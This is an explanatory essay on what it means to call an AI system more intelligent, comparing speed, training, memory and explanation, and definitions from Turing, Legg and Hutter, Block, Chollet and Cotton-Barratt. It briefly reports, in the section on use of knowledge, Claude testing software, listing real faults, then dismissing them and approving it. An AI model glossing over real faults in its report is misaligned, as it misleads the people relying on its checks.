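# What it means to call an AI system more intelligent

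## Four things that can make an AI system more intelligent

In everyday use, intelligence is the ability to learn and to solve problems. People apply the word to artificial intelligence (AI) systems in much the same way, usually to compare them. For example, a company announces that its new model is more intelligent than the last one, or a league table ranks one developer's model above another's. Most such comparisons are based on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with scoring rules, so that researchers can give different systems the same questions and count the right answers. A higher score usually means that something about the system has improved, but it is much weaker evidence about what has improved, because scores can rise for largely unrelated reasons.

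Four of those reasons matter most here: a system may compute more or faster, have learned better patterns, have kept more of its own experience, or be better at using and explaining what it knows.

### The four ingredients

Processing capacity is how much computation a system can do, how fast it can do it, and how much information it can work with at once. Two people may know the same method for multiplying 38 by 47 in their heads, but one finishes in ten seconds while the other needs a minute because they lose track of the partial results and have to start again. *Natural, Artificial, and Human Intelligences* (Pothos and Widdows, 2025) reviews psychological theories that base intelligence on the speed of information processing and others that base it on working memory, the amount a mind can hold and work on at one time. For AI, the clearest case is a change of hardware. According to OpenAI's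 announcement *Previewing Ultrafast mode* (2026), a new service runs the model GPT-5.6 Sol on Cerebras chips up to 14 times faster than the standard service.

Learned pattern recognition is a system's ability to use what training has stored in it to give a good answer at once, without working the problem out. A dermatologist who has seen hundreds of cases of shingles recognises the next one at a glance. A language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Canberra" just as immediately. Psychologists make a related distinction between crystallised intelligence, the ability to apply what one has learned, and fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems with little prior knowledge.

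Accumulated experience is what a system learns from its own activity after training and keeps for later use. A caretaker who has looked after one building for ten years knows which boiler valve sticks in a frost, which no course could have taught him. Anthropic's *How context affects Claude's performance and cost*, a lesson for users of its Claude models, describes a more modest AI example, in which an assistant writes down a preference on Tuesday and applies it in a new conversation on Thursday.

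The remaining ingredient has two parts. One is use of knowledge, which means applying stored knowledge to a task that calls for it. A student can recite Pythagoras' theorem and still not think of it when asked about a ladder against a wall, which is why teachers set problems that need a concept but differ from every problem in the lessons. *What is Intelligence?*, by the Canadian research institute Amii, makes this comparison with teaching. Language models show the same gap. When an engineer at Anthropic had Claude test software for faults, in early runs the model listed real faults, then wrote that they did not matter much and approved the software.

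Communicability is how far a system can put what it knows into a form that others can understand, check and apply. Two engineers may both work out why a bridge vibrates, but only one may write a report that lets a third engineer repair it. Likewise, one AI model may return only an answer, while another also returns steps that a reader can check. Pothos and Widdows give a reason to count this ability as part of intelligence. They trace human science and technology to communities of knowledge, which written language made possible and in which everyone relies on contributions from others that they know almost nothing about.

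### How a language model learns, answers and remembers

A language model is a neural network, a program that turns input into output through a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training sets the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds. The developer feeds the network text split into tokens (words or pieces of words) and has it predict each token from the ones before it. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the actual next token. Over weeks or months, these small changes to billions of initially random weights produce a model that writes fluent text. Anthropic notes that the model's store of facts is a by-product of training it to predict text. Further rounds of training teach the model to follow instructions. After release, the weights normally stay fixed, however many conversations the model has.

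To answer a question, the model repeats the same prediction one token at a time, adding each token to the text before computing the next. Because each token depends on the last, the chip cannot produce them all at once and has to fetch weights from memory again for every token. Speed therefore depends more on memory than on arithmetic, as the newsletter article *Cerebras* explains, and a chip with faster memory delivers the same answer sooner. *Accelerating GPT-5.6 Sol Ultrafast* (Er, 2026), written for the chip maker, gives the model's top speed as 750 tokens a second and claims no loss of quality. The quality claim comes from a seller, but it probably holds if the weights are unchanged.

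A reasoning model writes intermediate steps before it gives an answer. It might try one method, find that the result is too large, and try another. These steps are ordinary tokens, and generating them takes computation. Developers call this thinking compute, meaning computation used when someone poses a problem rather than earlier, during training. By the time of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), increasing thinking compute had become common practice among developers.

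The context window holds everything the model can take into account at one time, including its own intermediate steps. Anthropic's *Context windows*, a guide for programmers, likens the window to working memory and distinguishes it from the text used in training. The largest Claude models hold up to a million tokens, about three copies of *Moby-Dick*. When a conversation nears the limit, the application can have the model summarise it and continue from the summary, though details may be lost. The window empties when the session ends, and each new session "begins with no memory of what came before", according to Anthropic, as quoted by VentureBeat.

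What carries over between sessions depends on the harness, the software around a model that supplies its instructions, tools and memory. With Anthropic's *Memory tool*, for instance, Claude can create, read, change and delete files in a folder that persists between sessions. A later session starts with an empty context window. The harness or the model then loads notes from the folder into it, and the model reads them like any other text.

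### Where each ingredient sits

In such a system, learned pattern recognition is in the weights, and accumulated experience is in the files that the harness keeps. Processing capacity depends on the chips and the size of the context window. No single component is responsible for the use of knowledge, which shows in what the model does between reading a question and answering it, and depends on both the weights and the instructions in the context window. Communicability depends on the output text and partly on the reader.

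These four things overlap in real systems. A reasoning model's steps use computation, so they seem to count as processing capacity, but they also depend on what the model learned in training, including how to split up a problem and when to treat a result as unreliable. A model that hasn't learned to use extra reasoning computation well would gain little from ten times as much of it.

A system can store experience outside its weights as notes, but whether the notes help depends on the model that writes and reads them. In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) gave several models a notebook. Between problems, the model reviewed its earlier answers, without access to the correct ones, and rewrote the notebook. Its weights never changed. One test was 100 puzzles from the Game of 24, in which the player uses arithmetic to make 24 from four given numbers. OpenAI's GPT-4o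 scored 10% with plain instructions. It scored 19% with fuller instructions, which covered writing and running programs, and a notebook that the researchers kept empty. With a working notebook it scored 99%, because early on it found a short program that tries every combination, then saved and reused it. The fuller instructions alone don't explain this gain, since they raised the score only to 19%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the same kind of notebook, improved only from 12% to 14%. It kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never settled on a general method to store.

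A harness can also supply abilities that the weights lack, until a later model acquires them. The engineer at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.5 a one-sentence request for a program for making simple video games. Working alone, the model built an editor whose games did not work, because figures appeared on the screen but nothing responded to the controls. The same model built an editor with playable games when a harness divided the work among a planner, a builder and a tester, all of them Claude, but this cost more than 20 times as much. The comparison rests on one request and one person's judgement, so the size of the difference means little. With the successor model, Opus 4.6, the engineer dropped the part of the harness that cut the work into stages, and the tester also became unnecessary for many tasks. The weights now supplied an ability that the harness had supplied before, a change that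 could not be seen from the finished programs alone.

### One model in four variants

In this invented example, a single model has four variants. The fast variant runs the original weights on a chip that is ten times faster. The retrained variant has better weights and runs at the original speed. The notebook variant has the original weights and a harness that keeps notes across sessions. The explaining variant solves exactly the same problems as the original, at the same speed, but explains its solutions more clearly.

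Suppose a test has 100 questions and lasts an hour. The original model takes three minutes per question and gets 60% right, so it attempts 20 questions and scores 12. The fast variant finishes all 100 in half an hour and scores 60. The retrained variant gets 80% right but also attempts only 20, so it scores 16. The notebook and explaining variants score 12, because old notes don't help with these questions and explanations earn no marks.

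On an untimed test of 100 unfamiliar problems, each unlike the rest, the original system solves 40 and the retrained variant solves 55. The fast variant also solves 40, but finishes sooner. The notebook variant stays at 40 because notes about one problem don't help with the next. The explaining variant also solves 40.

The month-long job is to process 400 invoices for a small firm, 20 each working day, with a new session every morning. Half of the invoices are ordinary, and the original handles 180 of these (90%) correctly. The other half depend on 20 unwritten house rules, such as which supplier tends to bill for delivery twice. A bookkeeper corrects every mistake, but no rule comes up twice in a day, so a system without notes has lost the correction when the rule next comes up and repeats the mistake. The retrained variant handles 99% of the ordinary invoices correctly but still lacks the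 house rules, so it gets 198 right in total. The notebook variant gets each house rule wrong once and writes down the correction. It then handles 90% of the remaining 180 house-rule invoices correctly, which adds 162 to its 180 ordinary ones for a total of 342.

In the tutoring task, each system teaches a class one lesson on percentages, which all five systems have mastered. The score is the average rise in the pupils' marks on new problems.

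| System | Timed test: correct answers | Untimed test: problems solved | Month-long job: invoices handled correctly | Tutoring: marks gained by pupils |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 12 | 40 | 180 | 10 |
| Fast | **60** | 40 | 180 | 10 |
| Retrained | 16 | **55** | 198 | 10 |
| Notebook | 12 | 40 | **342** | 10 |
| Explaining | 12 | 40 | 180 | **20** |

Each variant comes first in one of the four trials. A developer could truthfully call any of them more intelligent than the original in one sense of the word, but no variant beats another in all four. The order within a trial also depends on its conditions. If the timed test lasts three and three-quarter hours, the retrained variant ties with the fast one at 60 correct answers; if it lasts five, the retrained variant wins by 80 to 60. If the class has a lesson every week for a term, the notebook variant can record what each pupil gets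 wrong, and may catch up with the explaining variant. Instead of answering faster, the fast variant could write ten times as many steps on each question in the same three minutes, which might make it more accurate.

Someone may object that only the retrained variant has become more intelligent and that the fast one is merely better equipped. *Disentangling competence and intelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, makes roughly this argument, counting processing speed and data storage towards a system's competence but not its intelligence. Developers sometimes draw the same distinction. Anthropic's *Fast mode*, the documentation for a setting that makes Claude write up to 2.5 times faster, says the setting brings "no change to intelligence or capabilities". The untimed column supports this usage, since speed adds nothing there. The usage fits less well with psychological theories that treat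 speed as central to human intelligence, or with tasks where success depends on speed. For example, OpenAI lists finding the cause of a system failure during an outage as a use for its faster service, and a correct answer that comes an hour late may be worth very little in that situation.

Even with the word narrowed in this way, it is hard to tell from a score which kind of variant it came from. Averaging the columns doesn't help. *Is “intelligence” a simple scalar quantity?*, a web page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book on the dangers of superintelligent AI, accepts that intelligence is not a single number. To make it one here, someone would have to decide how much a month of invoices counts against an hour of questions, and the winner would depend on that decision.

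Definitions and thought experiments can establish which of the four things a speaker means by "more intelligent." Human ability tests and correlations among benchmark scores can show which abilities tend to rise together. Experiments that change only one of the four things at a time can show which of them caused a gain. Observing systems at work can show whether the gain carries over to jobs that were not designed as tests.

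## Definitions of intelligence and the arguments over them

Experts have defined intelligence in dozens of ways, and many of their definitions favour one of the four ingredients over the others. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) lists 71 definitions: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopedias and groups of experts, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. The AI researchers Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum include speed, defining intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution rapidly among an immense number of possibilities. In 1921, the psychologist V. A. C. Henmon included the knowledge a person already has. His contemporary W. F. Dearborn defined intelligence as the capacity to learn or to profit by experience, and the American Heritage Dictionary mentions both acquiring and applying knowledge. None of the 71 definitions requires the ability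 to explain what one knows, though the Columbia Encyclopedia comes closest with "using language fluently".

Legg and Hutter focused more on what the definitions have in common. Most of them describe an individual who interacts with an environment, achieves some goal there, and adapts when the goal or the environment changes. They condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." An agent here is anything that acts, whether a person, an animal or a program.

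A more recent survey also found both agreement and doubt. For *Research Community Perspectives on "Intelligence" and Large Language Models*, Højer, Jakobsen and colleagues (2025) surveyed researchers in language technology, machine learning, neuroscience and other fields between November 2024 and January 2025. The 303 people who completed the survey chose which of ten criteria mattered to their use of the word "intelligence". Generalisation, meaning success with new kinds of data and situations, came first with 86%, followed by adaptability and reasoning with 83% each. Only 55% chose achieving goals, which is central to Legg and Hutter's definition. About 71% did not consider the language models of the time intelligent, and 62% thought that no existing test measures intelligence adequately.

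Respondents may agree less than these figures suggest, because two people who both tick "reasoning" can mean different things by it. Another 86 people started the survey without finishing it, and many stopped just before the questions about intelligence. Respondents were also judging language models that are now almost two years old.

The choice of definition can decide whether a claim about AI is true. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, applied several definitions to the claim that current systems have reached artificial general intelligence because they outperform a well-educated adult on many mental tasks. On the same evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under a definition based on task performance. It failed under a definition based on the full range of human mental abilities and under one based on efficient learning. It was undecided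 under an economic definition because there was too little data on whether the systems replace workers. One person chose the definitions and did the scoring, so the result is only an illustration.

### Only performance counts

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) thought it absurd to settle whether machines can think by surveying how people use the words. He replaced the question with a game in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine, each in a separate room, for a fixed time. The machine passes if the judge can't tell which is which. The judge doesn't have to define thinking or look inside the machine.

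But the result depends heavily on the judge. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block describes a 200-line program by Joseph Weizenbaum that imitated a psychiatrist. It looked for words such as "father" in what the user typed and replied with a stock question about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Judges also make the opposite mistake. In one contest, a judge took a human for a machine because he thought no human could know so much about Shakespeare. To pass, a machine has to hide some of its strengths, since instant arithmetic would give it away. The test is also of little use for comparing systems, because its only results are pass and fail. It can't show which of two systems that both pass is more intelligent.

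Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) keeps Turing's idea that only behaviour counts, but replaces the judge with a formula. In their set-up, an agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going, and the agent answers with an action. In one of their examples, the environment tosses two coins again and again, and the agent earns a dollar whenever it guesses the number of heads. With fair coins the best guess is always one. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after some rounds and changes its guess. Many games, puzzles and jobs fit this pattern, and the agent's goal in all of them is to collect as much reward as possible. The formula adds up its success everywhere:

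$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here $\pi$ (pi) is the agent and $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon of pi) is its intelligence. The letter $\mu$ (mu) is one environment, and $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1. $V_{\mu}^{\pi}$ is the total reward that agent $\pi$ can expect in environment $\mu$, so it lies between 0 and 1. $K(\mu)$ is the environment's complexity, measured as the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string has high complexity because it has no description much shorter than itself. The weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves with every extra bit, so the simplest environments count most. The sign $\sum$ means adding up the weighted rewards of all the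 environments.

Suppose there are only two environments, a coin game with a complexity of 3 bits and chess with a complexity of 10 (real programs would be much longer). The coin game then has a weight of 1/8 and chess a weight of 1/1024. A chess specialist that earns 0.1 in the coin game and 1.0 in chess scores about 0.013. A generalist that earns 0.9 in the coin game and 0.1 in chess scores about 0.113, more than eight times as much. *Universal Intelligence* likewise ranks Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, below a very basic learning program that only keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards, because that program can pick up simple regularities in almost any environment.

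The preference for simple environments comes from Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is the best bet. When asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ also produces those four numbers (for $k$ = 1, 2, 3 and 4) and then gives 58. An agent that bets on simple patterns will be wrong in some environments, but the weights ensure that it does well on average.

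No program can calculate this score, because finding the shortest program for an arbitrary environment is impossible in general and the sum has infinitely many terms. *Universal Intelligence* replies that a definition need not also be a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one without any regularity. Nobody can check for every possible regularity, but the definition is still useful and practical tests approximate it. Similarly, a researcher could approximate the score by running an agent in a large sample of randomly generated environments and weighting the results by program length. This is a fair defence of the formula as a definition, but any evidence that one language model is more intelligent than another in this sense is an approximation that depends on the sample the researcher chose.

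A harder problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in, or in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the choice of reference machine. Suppose that in another language the coin game takes 10 bits and chess takes 3. The weights swap, and the specialist now beats the generalist by 0.125 to 0.013, although neither has changed. Such shifts are limited, because a program in one language can always run in another with a translator, so its length grows by at most the length of the translator. But a shift of only seven bits changes a weight by a factor of 128. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter expect the choice among simple languages to matter little for highly capable agents, but admit that they have no elegant solution. Choosing a language therefore brings back some of the human judgement about which tasks matter that the formula was supposed to remove.

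The formula also ignores the resources a system uses. Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, defines intelligence as "adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources", so coping with limits is central to his definition. *Universal Intelligence* rejects making limited resources a condition of intelligence. It argues that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, nobody would call the rat more intelligent because its brain is smaller. Efficiency is important to engineers, but on this view it is a separate quantity, intelligence per unit of computation.

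The rat example is convincing, but the definition has odd consequences for AI. Because the environment waits for the agent's next move, a model that runs 14 times faster gets the same score unless it uses the extra speed to choose better moves. The harness that let Claude build playable games at more than 20 times the cost would get full credit for the games, with no deduction for the extra cost. Anyone who wants to call the cheaper of two equally successful systems more intelligent needs a different definition.

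In *The mistake of conflating intelligence and power*, the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel (2026) objected to defining intelligence as the ability to achieve one's goals across a wide range of domains. When he had offered that definition himself, someone asked whether it made Donald Trump the most intelligent person in the world, followed by Xi Jinping and Vladimir Putin. Patel concluded that he had defined power instead, and that by his definition Stalin was the most intelligent person who ever lived. He thinks powerful people succeed mostly because authority and trust lead very large numbers of people to cooperate with them. Inventive people don't always have that kind of success. Richard Trevithick, for example, invented the high-pressure steam engine but died poor.

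The natural reply is that a fair comparison must hold resources and authority equal. We would then compare what Trevithick and Stalin would each have achieved in Stalin's office, or in Trevithick's workshop. The Legg-Hutter formula already works like this, since every agent enters the same environments from the same starting point with the same possible actions. Patel's objection is therefore much stronger against the one-sentence definition, which doesn't mention starting points, than against the formula.

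Part of the objection still holds, although winning people's trust is partly a skill, and an environment that rewards persuasion would reward it. Patel accepts that a digital mind could have a politician's skills, but doubts that training AI systems on tasks such as coding brings them much closer to power. It is also hard to decide what counts as a resource. An assistant with access to a firm's email and bank account gets more done than the same model without them, but hardly anyone would call it more intelligent for that. Faster chips and notes from earlier sessions are less clear cases. Anyone who counts them as resources must give them to both systems before comparing, and the comparison then leaves out two of the four ways a system can improve.

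### How the answer is produced counts

Block argues that even perfect performance would not prove intelligence. He first strengthens Turing's test by removing the judge and defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to reply sensibly to anything anyone might say. He then describes a machine that has this capacity but, he thinks, no intelligence at all.

Block imagines a machine that holds a conversation by looking up its replies. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is finite, because English has a finite number of words. A large team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which one party's contributions make sense, and stores them in the machine. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its next line. When the person replies, the machine looks for conversations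 that begin with all three sentences so far, and continues in the same way. It can talk sensibly about anything for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of all its answers.

Block anticipates the reply that he has merely given "intelligent" a new meaning. He compares the machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once and plays well against both. Spectators take him for a genius until they learn that he is copying each grandmaster's moves against the other. They then withdraw their praise, although his moves haven't changed. This suggests that ordinary people already care about where a performance comes from. Block doesn't require intelligent beings to think as humans do, and he would call Martians intelligent even if they reasoned in some completely different way. He rules out only certain ways of producing an answer, including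 his machine's.

Block's argument has not persuaded defenders of the performance view. *Universal Intelligence* argues that an absurdly large lookup table would still solve a huge range of problems, and that this is all that matters. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a direct reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but argues that its linguistic behaviour shows this, not its inner processes. Block also admits that he can't say exactly what the machine lacks. He calls it a "richness" of processing, and suggests that it may be the use of general principles for learning and solving problems.

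A more practical objection is that nobody could ever build the machine. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10{,}000^{20}$, or $10^{80}$, strings of 20 words, which is roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. An hour of typing at 40 words a minute produces 2,400 words, and there are $10^{9600}$ possible strings of that length.

Most of those strings are gibberish, so the machine could leave many of them out, but this hardly helps. According to *Universal Intelligence*, people can predict English text so well that each character carries only about one bit of information. At six characters per word, counting the space, that is equivalent to 64 choices per word instead of 10,000. That still leaves about $10^{36}$ natural strings of 20 words and more than $10^{4300}$ for a full hour.

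This doesn't save the definition from Block's argument. Suppose someone defines a genuine banknote as one that no cashier can tell from a real one. A perfect forgery would meet that definition and still be a forgery, so the definition is wrong even if nobody can print forgeries that good. Block likewise needs only to show that his machine would count as intelligent under the performance definition if it existed.

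Any machine that people can build has far too little memory for the list. A language model with a trillion weights could not hold even the $10^{36}$ natural strings of 20 words. A machine that manages an hour of free conversation must therefore be composing its replies from something much more compact, such as rules or learned patterns. So in practice, sensible conversation on unpredictable subjects is good evidence that a system does more than look up answers, though it doesn't show what else the system does.

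Most benchmarks lack this protection. A system can score 100% on a test with 500 published questions by storing a table of only 500 answers. A language model can end up in a similar position without anyone intending it if its training text included the questions and answers. Block's argument therefore helps in interpreting benchmark scores, even though his example is far-fetched and he was asking whether a machine thinks, not which of two machines is more intelligent.

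### Efficiency of learning counts

In 2019 the AI researcher François Chollet proposed measuring how efficiently a system learns rather than how well it performs. In the summary by Aguilera Briones, Chollet defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires skill on novel tasks. A simplified formula is:

$$\text{intelligence} \approx \frac{\text{skill reached on new tasks}}{\text{prior knowledge} + \text{experience}}$$

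Prior knowledge is whatever the system has before it meets the task, and experience is the practice it gets on the task itself. Suppose two systems learn a new card game and both end up winning 90% of their games against the same opponent. The quick learner needs 10 practice games and the slow learner needs 10,000. A test at the end would give them equal scores. If neither knew anything useful beforehand, the quick learner is 1,000 times as intelligent under the formula. If both began with knowledge worth 90 practice games, their totals of prior knowledge and experience are 100 and 10,090, and the ratio falls to about 100.

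One advantage of this definition is that developers can't make a model more intelligent just by giving it more practice. A company can raise its model's score on a type of puzzle by training it on a million similar puzzles, but this increases the bottom of the fraction as well as the top. The paper *Defining Intelligence* makes a similar distinction, concluding that the evidence supports "artificial achievement and expertise" more than artificial intelligence. The distinction also applies to people. *Universal Intelligence* points out that standard intelligence tests may underrate someone who has a great capacity to learn but little schooling, and that a test in which the person learns from feedback would be fairer.

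The Legg-Hutter measure also gives higher scores to agents that learn quickly, because an agent that takes longer to find out what works collects less reward. Unlike Chollet's definition, it does not adjust for what the agent knew at the start, so an agent that begins with an expert's knowledge of the environment gets full credit for that knowledge.

This is hard to do for a language model. Developers train these models on much of the internet, which contains rules and strategy guides for thousands of card games. Nobody knows how many practice games this reading is worth for a new game. Even a complete list of the training text would not settle it, because there is no way to convert a page about whist into a number of rounds of the new game. The error can be large enough to reverse the result. If the quick learner began with knowledge worth 9,990 games and the slow learner with none, both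 totals are 10,000 and the two are equally intelligent. If the quick learner began with any more than that, the slow learner would be more intelligent.

Test designers can avoid part of the problem of measuring prior knowledge by choosing tasks where it helps less. These tasks require only what almost everyone knows and differ as much as possible from anything published. Chollet's ARC-AGI puzzles are an attempt at this. The approach works only while the tasks remain new, because developers can generate thousands of similar puzzles and train on those.

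Comparing two versions of one model is safer. If both versions have the same weights and differ only in how they keep notes, their prior knowledge is the same, whatever its size. The version that reaches the same skill after fewer examples is then the more efficient learner on that task. How much more efficient is still unknown. If one version needs 10 examples and the other needs 10,000, the first could be 1,000 times as efficient or, if their shared prior knowledge is enormous, only slightly more efficient.

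Another objection is that the definition can make knowledge look like a defect. An adult knows far more than a child, so an adult who learns the card game as quickly as a child is rated less intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* treats the comparison between children and adults as a question of time scale. A person may solve a hard problem at once through experience alone, or eventually by trying every possibility. On that view, intelligence is closest to how quickly someone adapts to a problem they could not solve at first. That speed is sensible to measure, but it isn't what most people want when they choose a doctor, and a company selling its model to hospitals will probably promote what the model already knows.

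### Stored knowledge and thinking are separate quantities

Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, suggested in 2025 that intelligence be described with two numbers instead of one. He borrowed the terms crystallised and fluid intelligence from psychology and redefined them so that they could apply to machines. A system's crystallised intelligence is how well it performs when it does hardly any thinking, as when a neural network gives its immediate response. Its fluid intelligence is how much better it performs when it uses all the thinking available to it. Thinking here includes the computation and the method for using it, such as writing out intermediate steps or, in a program that plays Go, searching through possible moves.

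Under Cotton-Barratt's definitions, if a model gets 50% of a set of problems right when it must answer immediately and 80% when it can reason without a time limit, its crystallised intelligence on those problems is 50 points and its fluid intelligence is 30. These meanings differ from the usual ones in psychology, where fluid intelligence concerns unfamiliar problems. For example, multiplying two ten-digit numbers is a familiar problem with a known method, but few people or models can do it without working through the steps, so Cotton-Barratt's definition counts the benefit of those steps as fluid intelligence.

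Knowledge and thinking can improve each other. A system uses what it knows to make good first guesses, then thinks to combine them into ideas it didn't have before. It tests those ideas and adds whatever works to its knowledge, so it can later solve similar problems with much less thought. For instance, a developer can have a model write out solutions to thousands of problems, keep the good ones, and train the next model on them. The new model then immediately gives some answers that the old one needed a long chain of steps to reach.

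This loop makes it harder to say what caused an improvement. A model's quick answers may be better this year because of thinking another model did last year. In terms of the four ingredients, processing capacity has turned into learned pattern recognition. If the system instead keeps the results in its own notes, the same thinking has turned into accumulated experience.

Cotton-Barratt imagines two extreme systems to show how far knowledge and thinking ability could diverge. The first reasons about as well as the best language models of early 2025, or slightly better, but its training has given it everything that civilisation would know after several hundred more years of progress. The second thinks far better than any human, with something like an IQ of 300, if such a number means anything, but knows only what people knew in the year 600. If asked how to treat an infected wound, the first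 system might immediately name a drug that nobody has invented yet. The second would not know about bacteria, though it might design an excellent series of experiments to find out why wounds become infected. The first system would score higher on a test of medical knowledge, and the second on a set of abstract puzzles. More facts about the two systems would not settle which is more intelligent.

The main difficulty is that the quantities are less separate than the definitions suggest. Cotton-Barratt himself says that thinking relies on stored concepts and rules of thumb, so a system with no knowledge would have nothing to think with. Subtracting one score from another can also mislead. If developers retrained the model in the earlier example to get 75% right immediately, while its score with full thinking stayed at 80%, its measured fluid intelligence would fall from 30 points to 5. Yet it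 may reason as well as before and have less need to do so on these problems.

The definitions remain useful if researchers report both scores instead of only the difference. Scores of 50 and 80 before retraining and 75 and 80 after it show that the model knows more but its best performance hasn't changed. To compare how well two models think, researchers can also choose problems that neither can answer immediately, so that both start near zero. Stored knowledge still affects the result but can't fully account for it. Both scores can be measured in the same model with the same weights, a practical advantage over Chollet's definition, in which one of the main quantities can't be measured.

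### What each definition counts

The definitions treat the four ingredients very differently. The table has separate columns for use of knowledge and communicability because no definition treats them alike.

| Definition | Processing capacity | Learned pattern recognition | Accumulated experience | Use of knowledge | Communicability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turing's test | Counts up to human level; penalises visible excess | Counts up to human level; penalises visible excess | Ignores, beyond a single conversation | Counts | Counts, if the style is human |
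| Legg-Hutter measure | Ignores speed and cost; counts better choices | Counts; prior training is free | Counts, and favours fast learners | Counts | Ignores, unless an environment rewards it |
| Block's view | Ignores | Denies credit for replies that others composed | Probably counts, as learning | Counts | Ignores; fluent replies prove nothing |
| Chollet's definition | Ignores | Penalises, as prior knowledge | Counts the skill gained; penalises the practice needed | Counts on new tasks | Ignores |
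| Cotton-Barratt's account | Counts, if thinking improves the result | Counts, as crystallised intelligence | Counts, once stored | Counts | Ignores |

The four invented variants of one model therefore fare differently under each definition. The fast variant can count as more intelligent under Cotton-Barratt's account if it spends its extra speed on longer reasoning, and under the Legg-Hutter measure if that reasoning leads to better moves. The retrained variant gains under both, but may rate lower under Chollet's definition if the extra training made it no better at learning new tasks. The notebook variant does well under any definition that counts learning on the job. Only Turing's test clearly allows the explaining variant to benefit from its explanations, and even there the judge could suspect a machine if an explanation is much clearer than a person would give. Its explanations would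 count under the Legg-Hutter measure only in an environment that rewards it for what its pupils later get right.

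## What human ability tests separate, and how AI systems score on them

Psychologists have tried to identify the abilities behind people's test scores by giving the same people many different tests and studying which scores correlate.

### One factor from many tests

In 1904 the British psychologist Charles Spearman reported that pupils who did well in one school subject tended to do well in the others, and even to be better at telling musical notes apart. Later researchers found the same pattern in almost every set of mental tests. They express it as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. A correlation of 0 means people who score high on one test do no better or worse than others on the second. A correlation of 1 means any increase in one score comes with a proportional increase in the other.

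Suppose 1,000 people take four tests. In the last, symbol matching, they compare simple shapes as fast as they can. The figures below are invented, but all the correlations are positive, as in real data.

| | Vocabulary | Arithmetic | Pattern puzzles | Symbol matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | 1 | 0.56 | 0.72 | 0.40 |
| Arithmetic | 0.56 | 1 | 0.63 | 0.35 |
| Pattern puzzles | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1 | 0.45 |
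| Symbol matching | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.45 | 1 |

Factor analysis is a method for working out whether a few underlying dimensions, known as factors, could have produced a table like this. The simplest version assumes a single factor. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor. If the factor is all that the tests have in common, the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings:

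$$r_{ij} = \lambda_i \lambda_j$$

Here $r_{ij}$ is the correlation between tests $i$ and $j$, and $\lambda_i$ (lambda) is the loading of test $i$. To find the loading of vocabulary, multiply its correlations with arithmetic and with pattern puzzles, then divide by the correlation between those two. The other two loadings cancel out, which leaves the square of vocabulary's own:

$$\lambda_{\text{vocabulary}}^2 = \frac{0.56 \times 0.72}{0.63} = 0.64, \quad \text{so} \quad \lambda_{\text{vocabulary}} = 0.8$$

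The same calculation gives 0.7 for arithmetic, 0.9 for pattern puzzles and 0.5 for symbol matching, and these four numbers reproduce the whole table. Psychologists call this factor the general factor, or g. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the differences in its scores that g accounts for, which here is 81% for pattern puzzles and 25% for symbol matching. The rest comes from abilities specific to each test and from chance.

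Real tables of correlations never fit this well. Two tests that both involve words usually correlate more strongly than their loadings on g predict, so they must share something besides g. In 1938 the American psychologist Louis Thurstone replaced Spearman's one factor with seven "primary mental abilities", including verbal fluency, spatial visualisation and perceptual speed. Pothos and Widdows point out that the two views are compatible if the narrower abilities form a layer beneath a general one.

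Factor analysis uses only the differences between the people who take the tests. If a new school course raised everybody's vocabulary score by ten points, every correlation and factor loading would stay the same. A g score also shows only where someone stands in a group, so it has no meaning for one person or one AI system without others for comparison.

### Fluid and crystallised ability

The psychologist Raymond Cattell introduced the distinction between fluid and crystallised ability in the 1940s. His later investment hypothesis proposed that people use their fluid ability to acquire knowledge. A child who quickly sees how a new kind of problem works learns more from each lesson and knows more after ten years of school. Crystallised ability therefore depends on past fluid ability, but also on time, interest and opportunity. A quick child who leaves school early may end up with a smaller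 vocabulary than a slower one who reads every evening.

Fluid ability declines over adult life, while crystallised ability rises. Someone aged 60 can therefore get the same total on a mixed set of tests as they did at 25, but with many fewer marks for puzzles and many more for vocabulary.

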